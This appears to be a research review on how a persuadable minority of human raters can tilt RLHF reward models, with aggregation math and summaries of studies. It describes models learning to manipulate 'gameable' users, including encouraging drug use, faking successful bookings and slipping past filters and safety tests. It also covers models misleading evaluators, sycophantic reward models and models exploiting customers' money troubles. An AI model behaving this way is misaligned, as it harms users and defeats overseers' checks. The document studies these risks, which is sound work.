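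Differences between people account for only part of the gap between the quarters, because the forest also used which theory each person had chosen, which experiment they took part in and which model they talked with. The estimated swing was 38.7 points for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51. The totals in the table vary just as much between models, from 15.5 to 41.4. Many people in the least movable quarter may simply have talked with the GPT-4o that had to be accurate, and many in the most movable quarter with one of the newer models.

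The experiments left out people who were already sure about their theory. Such people are harder to persuade, so including them would probably have shown larger differences.

### How large are the measured differences?

These studies use different scales, and some compare persuasion with no persuasion while others compare two opposite arguments. One way to compare results across them is to divide the difference between two groups' effects by the average of those effects. A ratio of 0 means both groups moved equally far, and a ratio of 0.67 means one moved twice as far as the other.

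| Study | Groups | Effects (points) | Gap divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coppock, flat tax, online workers | Republicans and Democrats | 1.13 and 0.54 | 0.7 |
| Coppock, flat tax, policy professionals | Republicans and Democrats | 0.52 and 0.29 | 0.6 |
| Lin and colleagues, psychedelics | Strong opponents and strong supporters | 14.8 and 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Costello and colleagues | Most and least movable quarters | 39.1 and 17.5 | 0.8 |
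| Costello and colleagues | High and low trust in AI | About 34 and 23 | 0.4 |

The last row compares people one standard deviation above and below average trust, assuming that the average swing was halfway between those of the two quarters. This comparison is probably the best guide to how much a single trait matters, because the gap between the quarters also reflects differences in models and topics. By this estimate, trusting people move about one and a half times as far as distrustful people.

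The measured differences are moderate. They are too large to support the strong form of Coppock's claim, but none of these studies found a group that moves ten times as far as everyone else. A company that screened out evaluators with high trust in AI would reduce the average effect somewhat, but many susceptible evaluators would remain.

The variation that the measured traits leave unexplained is much harder to estimate. Costello and colleagues don't give a percentage, but their results allow a rough calculation. The confidence intervals in the first experiment imply that changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 17 points when the model argued for the theory and 24 when it argued against it. Nobody had both conversations, so the standard deviation of individual swings could be anything from about 7 points (24 − 17) to 41 (24 + 17). If the forest's estimates follow a bell curve,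 the gap between the quarters implies a standard deviation of 8 to 9 points for those estimates.

The forest could therefore have explained nearly all of the variation in swings or less than a twentieth of it. If people's responses to the two arguments are unrelated, the standard deviation of the swings is about 29 points and the forest explains roughly 8% of their variance. Much of the other 92% would be random fluctuation, but some could be real susceptibility that the recorded traits don't predict. The Talk2AI project measured only how much people felt they had changed their minds, and the recorded traits and conversation features left about 83% of the variation in that measure unexplained.

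"Everyone moves a little" fairly describes most groups that researchers have compared, but they haven't shown that it describes individuals. The large changes in the conspiracy experiments suggest that it doesn't.

### People whose opinions move and people who act

Persuasion can affect actions and opinions differently, and an evaluator's rating is both. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty and facial recognition. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling. The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the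 first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The researchers then checked whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a model that was free to combine all the strategies.

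These correlations are between conditions, not between people. Suppose one person in five responds to the AI at all. One strategy moves these people's opinions by 40 points and another by 20, but all of them sign under both strategies. Everyone whose opinion moved also signed, but knowing a strategy's effect on opinion wouldn't help predict its effect on signing. The correlations are also imprecise because they rest on so few conditions. With 15 conditions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is wider.

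Two studies found different effects depending on whom or what people already supported. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found effects on opinion mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, and effects on signing mainly among people who had. Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the US election. The AI changed candidate preferences mainly among supporters of the other candidate, and raised people's stated likelihood of voting mainly among supporters of the candidate it was promoting.

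The fourth conspiracy experiment measured belief and behaviour in the same people. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Changes in belief correlated with changes in what people would share at 0.41 when the model argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it. Noise in both measures would make the correlation look weaker than it is, but many people evidently changed one without changing the other much.

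Ratings may follow opinions more closely than signatures do, because pressing a button takes almost no effort and is meant to report an opinion. But the people whose opinions move most aren't necessarily the ones whose ratings change, because whether a rating changes also depends on how close the person already was to approving the answer.

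## How many evaluators must be swayed to change what a model learns?

Changing what a model learns can take only a few swayed evaluators or more than 40% of them, depending on how the company combines their ratings, what the other evaluators think of the same answers, and whether the model can behave differently with different people. Nobody knows what share of real evaluators a model could sway, so the examples below use invented numbers.

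### When the model treats everyone the same

Suppose that a model can write either honestly or in a misleading style, and must write the same way for everybody. The misleading style raises ratings by g among susceptible evaluators, who make up a share q of the total. It lowers ratings by c among everyone else, because they notice that something is off. If training rewards the average rating, the misleading style pays only when:

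qg > (1 − q)c

Suppose 2% of evaluators are susceptible (q = 0.02), the misleading style turns all their thumbs down into thumbs up (g = 1), and it makes everyone else 10 percentage points less likely to press thumbs up (c = 0.1). The gain is 0.02 and the loss is 0.098, so training pushes the model towards honesty. The misleading style would break even if about 9% of evaluators were susceptible.

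The loss among everyone else matters as much as the number of susceptible people. If the style loses only 1 percentage point among everyone else, the loss falls to 0.0098, and a susceptible share of 2% is more than enough. If it loses nothing, a single susceptible evaluator is enough to give it a net gain. The style could easily lose nothing on questions like those in Anthropic's trial of analysts, where both options were defensible.

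The style's average effect on ratings is the gain minus the loss, qg − (1 − q)c. Training rewards any style that raises the average rating, even slightly, so small average effects are less reassuring than they look.

### When the model can tell people apart

A model that uses the misleading style only with people who seem susceptible avoids most of the loss. If it finds 80% of the susceptible evaluators and wrongly picks 5% of the others, then with the same numbers as before, the gain is 0.02 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.016 and the loss is 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0049. The style now produces a net gain, whereas using it on everybody produced a large net loss.

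The model doesn't have to be good at identifying susceptible people. In the example, three-quarters of the people it picks aren't susceptible, because there are so many more of them. It still gains overall as long as it picks susceptible people about five times as often as others. No one has to program it to look for them, either. If people who write in a certain way tend to reward flattery, training can teach the model to associate that way of writing with the reward. In some experiments, models have learned to single out users.

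### Panels of evaluators

Companies can reduce each evaluator's influence by having several people rate the same answer and going with the majority. Suppose one evaluator in ten is susceptible and always approves a misleading answer, while everyone else always rejects it. A single evaluator approves the answer 10% of the time. A panel of three approves it only if at least two members are susceptible, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

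But one susceptible member still decides the result when the other two disagree. About 24% of panels have exactly one susceptible member. If everyone else is equally likely to choose either answer, the other two members split half the time, so one susceptible person decides the outcome in about 12% of panels. The table shows how often the misleading answer wins, depending on how the other evaluators vote:

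| Other evaluators who choose the misleading answer | It wins with one evaluator | It wins with a panel of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 19% | 9% |
| 30% | 37% | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | 57% |

A majority vote exaggerates whatever most evaluators already tend to do. It protects well against a few susceptible evaluators when everyone else can see that the answer is bad, but makes the outcome slightly worse when everyone else is guessing.

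These figures also assume that the company draws its panels from a very large population, but rating teams can be small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers for InstructGPT, an early assistant, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic sent high-priority tasks to around 30 workers. If one person in ten is susceptible, a random team of 30 has about a 4% chance of containing no susceptible people and a 7% chance of containing six or more.

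Some people also rate far more than others. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that a small, persistent minority of crowd workers did most of the work on a large image-labelling project, roughly following the rule that 20% of people do 80% of the tasks. In a team of 100 with that pattern, five susceptible people would supply about 20% of the ratings if all were among the busiest 20, and about 1% if none were.

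### How votes become scores

Most reward models pool the evaluators' choices and use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the scores of answers A and B, r_A and r_B, determine how likely an evaluator is to prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. With enough choices between the same two answers, the gap becomes the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses.

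Suppose that 5% of evaluators always prefer the misleading answer and the rest split evenly. The misleading answer wins 52.5% of comparisons, and its score is higher than the honest answer's by ln(52.5/47.5), or about 0.10. If the other 95% instead prefer the honest answer by 60 to 40, the misleading answer wins 43% of comparisons, and its score is lower by about 0.28.

In a straight choice between two answers, the misleading one gets the higher score only if it wins more than half the votes. The share of evaluators that the model must sway therefore depends on how the rest vote:

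| How the other evaluators vote (honest to misleading) | Share the model must sway |
|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | Any |
| 51 to 49 | 2% |
| 55 to 45 | 9% |
| 60 to 40 | 17% |
| 70 to 30 | 29% |
| 90 to 10 | 44% |

### What the optimizer does with a small gap

The optimizer can turn a score gap as small as 0.10 into a large change in behaviour. The size of the change depends on the KL penalty, which the optimizer subtracts from the score when the model moves away from its starting point. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. The penalty is used because a model that strays too far may produce strange text that the reward model overrates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used the penalty this way, as did InstructGPT's developers.

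The developers set the strength of the penalty with a coefficient, β. If training finds the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, it multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by:

e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

With a gap of 0.10 and a β of 0.02, the odds of the misleading answer rise about 150-fold. A model that originally gave the two answers equally often now gives the misleading one 99% of the time. A model that originally gave the misleading answer 1% of the time now gives it 60% of the time. If the model originally gave that answer once in a million times, it still gives it only about 150 times in a million.

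Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. The same gap would raise the odds less than threefold at β = 0.1 and about 22,000-fold at β = 0.01. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used 0.02 and 0.03, so the value in the example is realistic.

The amplification favors the honest answer just as much when that answer is ahead. If the other evaluators prefer the honest answer by 60 to 40, the odds of the misleading answer fall more than a millionfold, and the 5% who always choose it have practically no influence. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a population prefers one answer by 80 to 20, and even with a β of 0.1, the ideal optimizer would produce that answer 99.9999% of the time.

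A susceptible minority matters most when it changes the result of a close vote. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which there is no penalty. The model then always gives the answer with more votes, however small the lead, so a tiny change in the votes can make it always give the other answer instead.

A model that can tell people apart can also learn to favour a misleading answer for some of them, even if that answer loses overall. Suppose 2% of evaluators are susceptible and always choose the misleading answer, while the rest prefer the honest answer by 60 to 40. The misleading answer then wins only 41% of comparisons overall, but it wins 55% among the people picked in the earlier example, about a quarter of whom are susceptible. If the reward model can recognise people in this group from their conversations, it can learn to score the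 misleading answer higher for them, and the optimizer can amplify that difference.

In real training, the optimizer may stop well short of the formula's ideal result, and the reward model has to estimate the gap from limited data. Distinguishing a 52.5% win rate from an even split with 80% probability would take about 3,100 comparisons. A misleading style that works on 5% of people therefore has to appear in many comparisons before the reward model can learn it reliably. In smaller datasets, chance could easily produce a gap of the same size in either direction, and the optimizer would amplify that gap too.

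### Tilted scores in real reward models

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked for this kind of tilt in publicly available reward models. Sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. For each question where a user had suggested a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

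They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic where the scores favoured agreement and less sycophantic where they favoured correction. This supports the claim that optimization amplifies whichever behaviour the scores favour.

The experiment doesn't show how many evaluators caused the tilt toward agreement. A few may have strongly preferred agreement, or nearly all may have slightly preferred it. The result also isn't evidence that a model changed anyone's mind, since people may simply like responses that agree with them.

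Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the response. A user with a mistaken belief is likely to favour a response that repeats it, while an independent annotator may not share the mistake. The researchers haven't tested this, but if they are right, users' ratings are riskier than annotators' even when both groups are equally susceptible.

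The weight a company gives each kind of rating also matters. In an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI says it believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal gets 20% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.14 lower overall. Raising that weight to 40% puts the flattering answer 0.02 ahead, so the model learns to flatter even though no evaluator has changed their mind.

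### Pooled choices follow an old voting rule

Evaluators often compare more than two answers to the same question, and the honest answer may then not rank first even if a majority prefers it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooling different people's choices in a Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating each of the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons chosen evenly from all possible pairs.

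Suppose evaluators compare four answers: an honest one, a misleading one and two poor ones. Seventy per cent of evaluators rank the honest answer first and the misleading one second. The model has swayed the other 30%, who rank the misleading answer first and the honest one last. The honest answer beats each alternative 70% of the time. The misleading answer beats the honest one only 30% of the time but beats both poor answers every time, so its average win rate is 77%. The misleading answer therefore has the higher average win rate, even though most evaluators prefer the honest one.

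With this pattern of votes, the model has to sway just over a quarter of evaluators when there are four answers, and just over a ninth when there are nine. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. This pattern is extreme, though, because persuaded evaluators have to prefer even poor answers to the honest one. An evaluator could also vote this way on purpose, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences.

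Choices between answers also don't show how strongly people feel. The researchers give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. The well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. If leaving the grants out helps 80% of users by 1 unit each and harms the other 20% by 20 units each, users are worse off on average, but the answer without the grants still wins because most users prefer it.

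Giving each evaluator one vote limits the influence of the people whom the model persuades most. Someone it moves by 50 points gets the same vote as someone it moves by 5, whereas in an average of ratings from 0 to 100, the first person's shift would count ten times as much. A small group can still decide a close vote, because voting only limits how much the size of each person's shift matters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training reward models to predict the distribution of evaluators' scores for an answer instead of a single number. Developers can then look for answers that evaluators disagree about, or train on a score near the bottom of the distribution. With the second approach, high scores from a few evaluators would no longer help an answer that the rest scored low.

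They tested this on a dataset in which some evaluators had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response to the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of the new method, which scores each response near the bottom of its range of predicted scores, cut this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But the evaluators disagreed because they had different instructions, so the result doesn't show that the method would detect disagreement caused by persuasion. Training on low scores also gives more influence to anyone who strongly dislikes an answer, including people whom a model has persuaded to dislike an honest answer.

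### Medians, trimmed means and what they cost

Another approach is to use an average that a few extreme ratings can't move. Suppose four evaluators rate an answer 30 out of 100 and a fifth, whom the model has swayed, rates it 100. The mean is 44, but the median, the middle rating, is still 30. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest ratings before averaging, is also 30. To change the median, the model would have to sway three of the five.

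*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows the same thing for AI leaderboards. If the leaderboard uses a mean, a developer can raise a model's result by improving any of its test scores. If it uses a median, an improvement helps only when it pushes a score past the threshold for winning. Medians therefore protect against large shifts in a few people's scores, but they still change when most people shift slightly. If the model had moved all five evaluators from 30 to 40, the median would also have risen by 10 points.

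Nvidia used a form of trimming to build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Three to five annotators rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers averaged the three ratings that agreed most, but discarded the comparison if even those three differed by more than 2 points.

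Keeping only the three closest of five ratings would usually remove a lone susceptible annotator. But people swayed by the same argument are likely to agree with each other, while independent critics may not. Suppose that positive ratings favor the second answer, which is misleading. Two swayed annotators both give 2, and the other three give −3, −2 and 1. The mean of all five ratings is 0, a tie. The three closest ratings are 1, 2 and 2, so the procedure drops both critics and records a clear win for the misleading answer.

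Trimming also removes ratings from people who disagree because they are right. Suppose four annotators like an answer about combining two medicines, but a fifth, a pharmacist, gives it the lowest possible rating because the combination is dangerous. The ratings alone don't show whether the outlier came from an expert or from a susceptible person who fell for a bad argument, so a median or trimmed mean ignores it in either case.

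Filtering out disagreement could discard a lot of information, because disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators clearly disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of the comparisons in one dataset. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and is worth removing, but some comes from knowledge or needs that other annotators don't share.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical version of the trade-off. They studied evaluators who misreport their preferences to steer a model, and showed that under one existing method, a single such evaluator could ruin the result for everyone by exaggerating a preference about something the others don't care about. A swayed evaluator who sincerely holds a strong preference of this kind could have a similar effect.

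They propose estimating each evaluator's preferences separately and taking the median, which greatly reduces the gain from exaggerating. But they prove that any method that completely removes the incentive to lie can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, where k is the number of evaluators (one-fortieth with 40 evaluators). That worst case is extreme, and under extra assumptions their median method can come close to the best result.

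A different solution is to give each group influence in proportion to its size. Under a rule called random dictatorship, the system picks an evaluator at random and follows that person's preference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that nobody can gain by lying under this rule, given a simplified model of people's preferences.

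Random dictatorship stops the model from amplifying a narrow majority, so it protects minorities whether they are right or wrong. When 5% of evaluators always choose the misleading answer and the rest split evenly, the model gives that answer 52.5% of the time, instead of 99% under the ordinary optimizer. But when the rest prefer the honest answer by 60 to 40, the model still gives the misleading one 43% of the time, whereas the ordinary optimizer would almost eliminate it. Kim and colleagues also show that pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to apply the rule exactly, and they offer an approximation that limits how much any group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

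Panels, medians and trimmed means all require several people to judge the same answer. A company can arrange that for annotators, but users usually rate their own private conversations. If a model sways a user, there is no second rating for comparison. The company could ask annotators to rate a sample of those conversations, but the model's argument might sway them as well.

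## Can a model learn which people are susceptible?

In simulations, a model trained on users' ratings can learn to identify the few users who will reward harmful answers, and give such answers only to them. Nobody has shown this happening with real people. Studies with real people suggest only that training on ratings can make a model better at pleasing people in general, and perhaps at misleading them.

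### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first direct demonstration. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, freely available model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the simulated users' backgrounds and opening messages, and another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on these examples, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

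| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | Pretend the booking worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Play down the risks so that the user tries it |
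| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if harmful behaviour can get positive feedback from them. In the first runs every user was gameable, and the model learned the behaviours in the table within a few rounds of training. Google's Gemma 2 models did the same, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

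The more realistic test mixed gameable users with others in the therapy setting. The model could read notes about each user. Gameable users might be described as treating the therapist's words as absolute truth, while the others were described as making their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share fell.

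One example used two versions of the same man, a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small hit. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it warned him about relapsing and suggested alternatives.

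The way a company selects its training examples can magnify a small group's influence. If it uses the highest-rated sixteenth of all conversations as positive examples, and the 2% of users who are gameable give the highest ratings, those users supply nearly a third of the positive examples.

### Which cues the model can use

The notes in the main experiment made it almost explicit which users were gameable, so Williams and colleagues also tried weaker cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use this cue even faster than the notes about gullibility, perhaps because describing a user as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first.

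Another version had no notes, and the users' opening messages were hard to tell apart. The model struggled with only one turn but had no trouble with two.

In the hardest version, gameable users and other users had identical opening texts, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

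That success depends on half of the users being gameable. If the same rates held when only 2% were, just 7% of the harmful conversations would be with gameable users. With the invented gains and losses from the previous section, the model would lose slightly more in ratings from this behaviour than it gained. Williams and colleagues expect the model to adjust to the share of gameable users, so it might become more selective or give up the behaviour. They didn't test identical opening texts with only 2% of users gameable.

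### Safety tests and attempted fixes

Standard safety tests barely detected the change. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the scores of the model trained with 2% gameable users were indistinguishable from the original's.

The harmful behaviour carried over to new topics and sometimes to entirely different settings, so memorising particular conversations doesn't explain it. But a general test doesn't include the cues that set off the behaviour, so a model that misbehaves only with certain people will usually pass it.

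They first tried mixing public datasets of safe and unsafe answers into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these datasets made up three quarters of the examples. It did improve the models' scores on the safety tests, so a company relying on those scores could think it had solved the problem.

The second fix was to have GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed many subtler cases. With filtering, the booking model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they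 really wanted to travel in such weather.

A stronger filter might do better, since GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024. But filtering also changes what training rewards, so if the filter catches lies but misses gentle discouragement, the model will learn to use gentle discouragement.

Reading the model's reasoning might not reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write private notes before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice in those notes as good for the user. They warn that such notes may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

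### How far the simulation reaches

The experiment shows that a model trained this way can learn to identify a susceptible minority if one exists and its members show detectable signs of susceptibility. It doesn't show how common such people are, because the researchers wrote the susceptibility into the simulation. Language models also supplied the ratings, following instructions about how each kind of user would respond.

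The cues were also much more reliable than real ones, because every user who liked red was gameable and no user who liked blue was. In the human studies described earlier, the best predictors, such as trust in AI, distinguished people who were persuaded more from people who were persuaded somewhat less. A model relying on such cues would make many more mistakes, and each mistake with someone who dislikes the harmful answer would count against it.

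Being gameable is also different from being susceptible to persuasion. The gambler in the therapy setting already wants to gamble and gives a high rating for approval, so the model doesn't have to change the gambler's mind. The advice setting comes closer to persuasion because its users are undecided, but the researchers made all of them gameable. So the 2% result shows a model finding people who reward harmful agreement. The difference may not matter much for training, because the optimizer responds to higher ratings whatever the reason for them.

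Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. Their argument requires only that a few real users would reward harmful answers, which they think is plausible. They didn't test real users because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

### What a model knows about its evaluators

Paid annotators have some protection from this because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that the model can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators on average, not ones that exploit a particular annotator's weakness.

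Suppose half of a company's annotators overrate flattering answers and mark down technical jargon, while the other half do the opposite. Using either style on everyone would not raise a model's average rating, but a model that could identify each annotator's type would get higher ratings from both halves by flattering the first and using jargon with the second.

Anonymity keeps a model from singling out individual annotators, but if nearly all of them overrate confident answers, the model can still learn to sound confident.

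The protection weakens when annotators rate their own conversations. Anthropic's workers did this in the 2022 project described in the previous section, and Williams and colleagues name that project as the main exception to their point. What annotators write can reveal how they think, and in the simulation two turns were enough to tell apart users whose opening messages were very similar. A company could reduce the risk by having one person hold the conversation and another rate it.

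If a company assigns medical answers to doctors and code to programmers, the subject of a question may also reveal the evaluator's profession. The model still couldn't single out an individual, but it could learn weaknesses that most doctors share.

Ordinary users have no such protection, because they nearly always rate their own conversations. Many chatbots also store facts about users between conversations, much like the notes in the simulation. A long history gives the model more chances to detect something that predicts high ratings, even if neither the company nor the user knows what it is.

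### Misleading annotators in general

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more misleading without singling anyone out. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged the models' work without knowing whether it came from before or after this training. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each.

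| Task and source of reward | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41% | 65% | 71% |
| Stories, general reward model | 47% | 70% | 76% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 30% | 48% | 90% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved their work more often. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and kept their arguments more consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all the simple tests that the students wrote.

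These results don't seem to come from only a few susceptible people. If training had made only a tenth of evaluators worse, and everyone else had been equally likely to get better or worse, about 55% would have had a higher error rate. The actual shares were between 71% and 90%, although the 90% is nine out of only ten students.

Other researchers have since disputed whether ordinary training would produce such a model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the experiment. (Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users.) During training, the code cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length, which removed the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model wasn't given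 the stories at all, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the stories with the general reward model. They supplied the full text, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared.

They blame the missing text for the original result. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, the model stayed close to guessing and the pattern still didn't return, so the newer model or the added reasoning must have mattered too. They also counted a model as gaming the reward only if its accuracy fell while its reward rose. That excludes a model that became more convincing without changing in accuracy, which is close to what Wen and colleagues had reported.

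In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues defend the set-up, arguing that many companies also shorten texts during training and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. They stand by their claim that the models became misleading without anyone intending it.

Nobody in this dispute has repeated the human part of the study. That part remains good evidence that these particular models fooled more people after training, and that most evaluators were affected. It is much weaker evidence that a company whose models and evaluators had the necessary information would get the same result. Chandna and colleagues also tested only one of the three versions. They found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model, so the finding about programs is still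 open.

### Tailoring an argument and choosing whom to persuade

A model could use information about people either to tailor its argument to each person or to choose whom to try to persuade. Most experiments on personalisation test only the first use.

The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), the debate experiment mentioned earlier. In it, 900 participants each debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents received details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's position were about 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these details than when it was a human without them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%).

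The two conditions in that comparison differ in both the opponent and the information the opponent had. Without the details, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human, which suggests that the details helped. But, as with subgroups, only a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the details could establish that.

Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of the information in their 2025 British trials by comparing AI models that had personal details with AI models that didn't. They tried three methods:

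- putting the participant's first rating and written reasons into the model's instructions;
- training the model on conversations labelled with participants' opinions and nine personal details, such as age and party;
- using a reward model that took the same information into account when choosing replies.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any trial. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of AI persuasion, reviews earlier work in which some experiments found that tailored messages work better, while other large ones found little benefit over a good general prompt.

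Both groups in the British trials talked with a model that could answer their objections, so even the version without personal details could adapt to each person. The small estimate of 0.43 points measures only what the personal details added, so it doesn't mean that responding to the individual is useless.

The estimate also provides little evidence about the effect of choosing whom to persuade, because the researchers assigned people at random and the models tried to persuade everyone in the persuasive groups. Suppose a message moves one person in ten by 50 points and moves everyone else 5 points in the opposite direction. Its average effect is only half a point, but a model that sent the same message only to that tenth would move each of them by 50 points.

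Choosing well requires knowing who those people are, and the estimated differences between people are much smaller in real experiments than in this example. In the conspiracy experiments, the estimated effect was only about twice as large in the most persuadable quarter of participants as in the least persuadable quarter.

### Using what customers disclose

A model may exploit a difficulty that someone mentions even if it wasn't trained on that person's ratings. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as customer-service assistants for invented customers. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then instructed it to promote the other. Some customers mentioned a difficulty, such as being very short of money, and others said the opposite.

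In one case, a model normally advised a customer who was short of money to take a $420 refund over a $150 travel voucher. After the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money problems in this way. Across the nine freely available models, the hidden goal increased the use of customers' finances as a sales argument by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those for whom money was no problem. The equivalent figure for distress was 6.7 points. But customers who said they knew little about the subject were 3.4 points less exposed than those who said they knew a lot, and having nobody to ask made no clear difference.

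The newest models weren't consistently worse. The effect was about 20 points for Gemini-3.6-Flash, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most about 2% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini used the fact that someone had money problems less often than the fact that someone had none. Developers can evidently build a capable model that doesn't do this.

Jiang and colleagues call this targeting, but it is closer to tailoring an argument, because the assistants had the same goal with every customer. The study also can't show whether these arguments would have worked. According to Jiang and colleagues, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut and colleagues, 2026), a study with 10,101 participants, found that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds.

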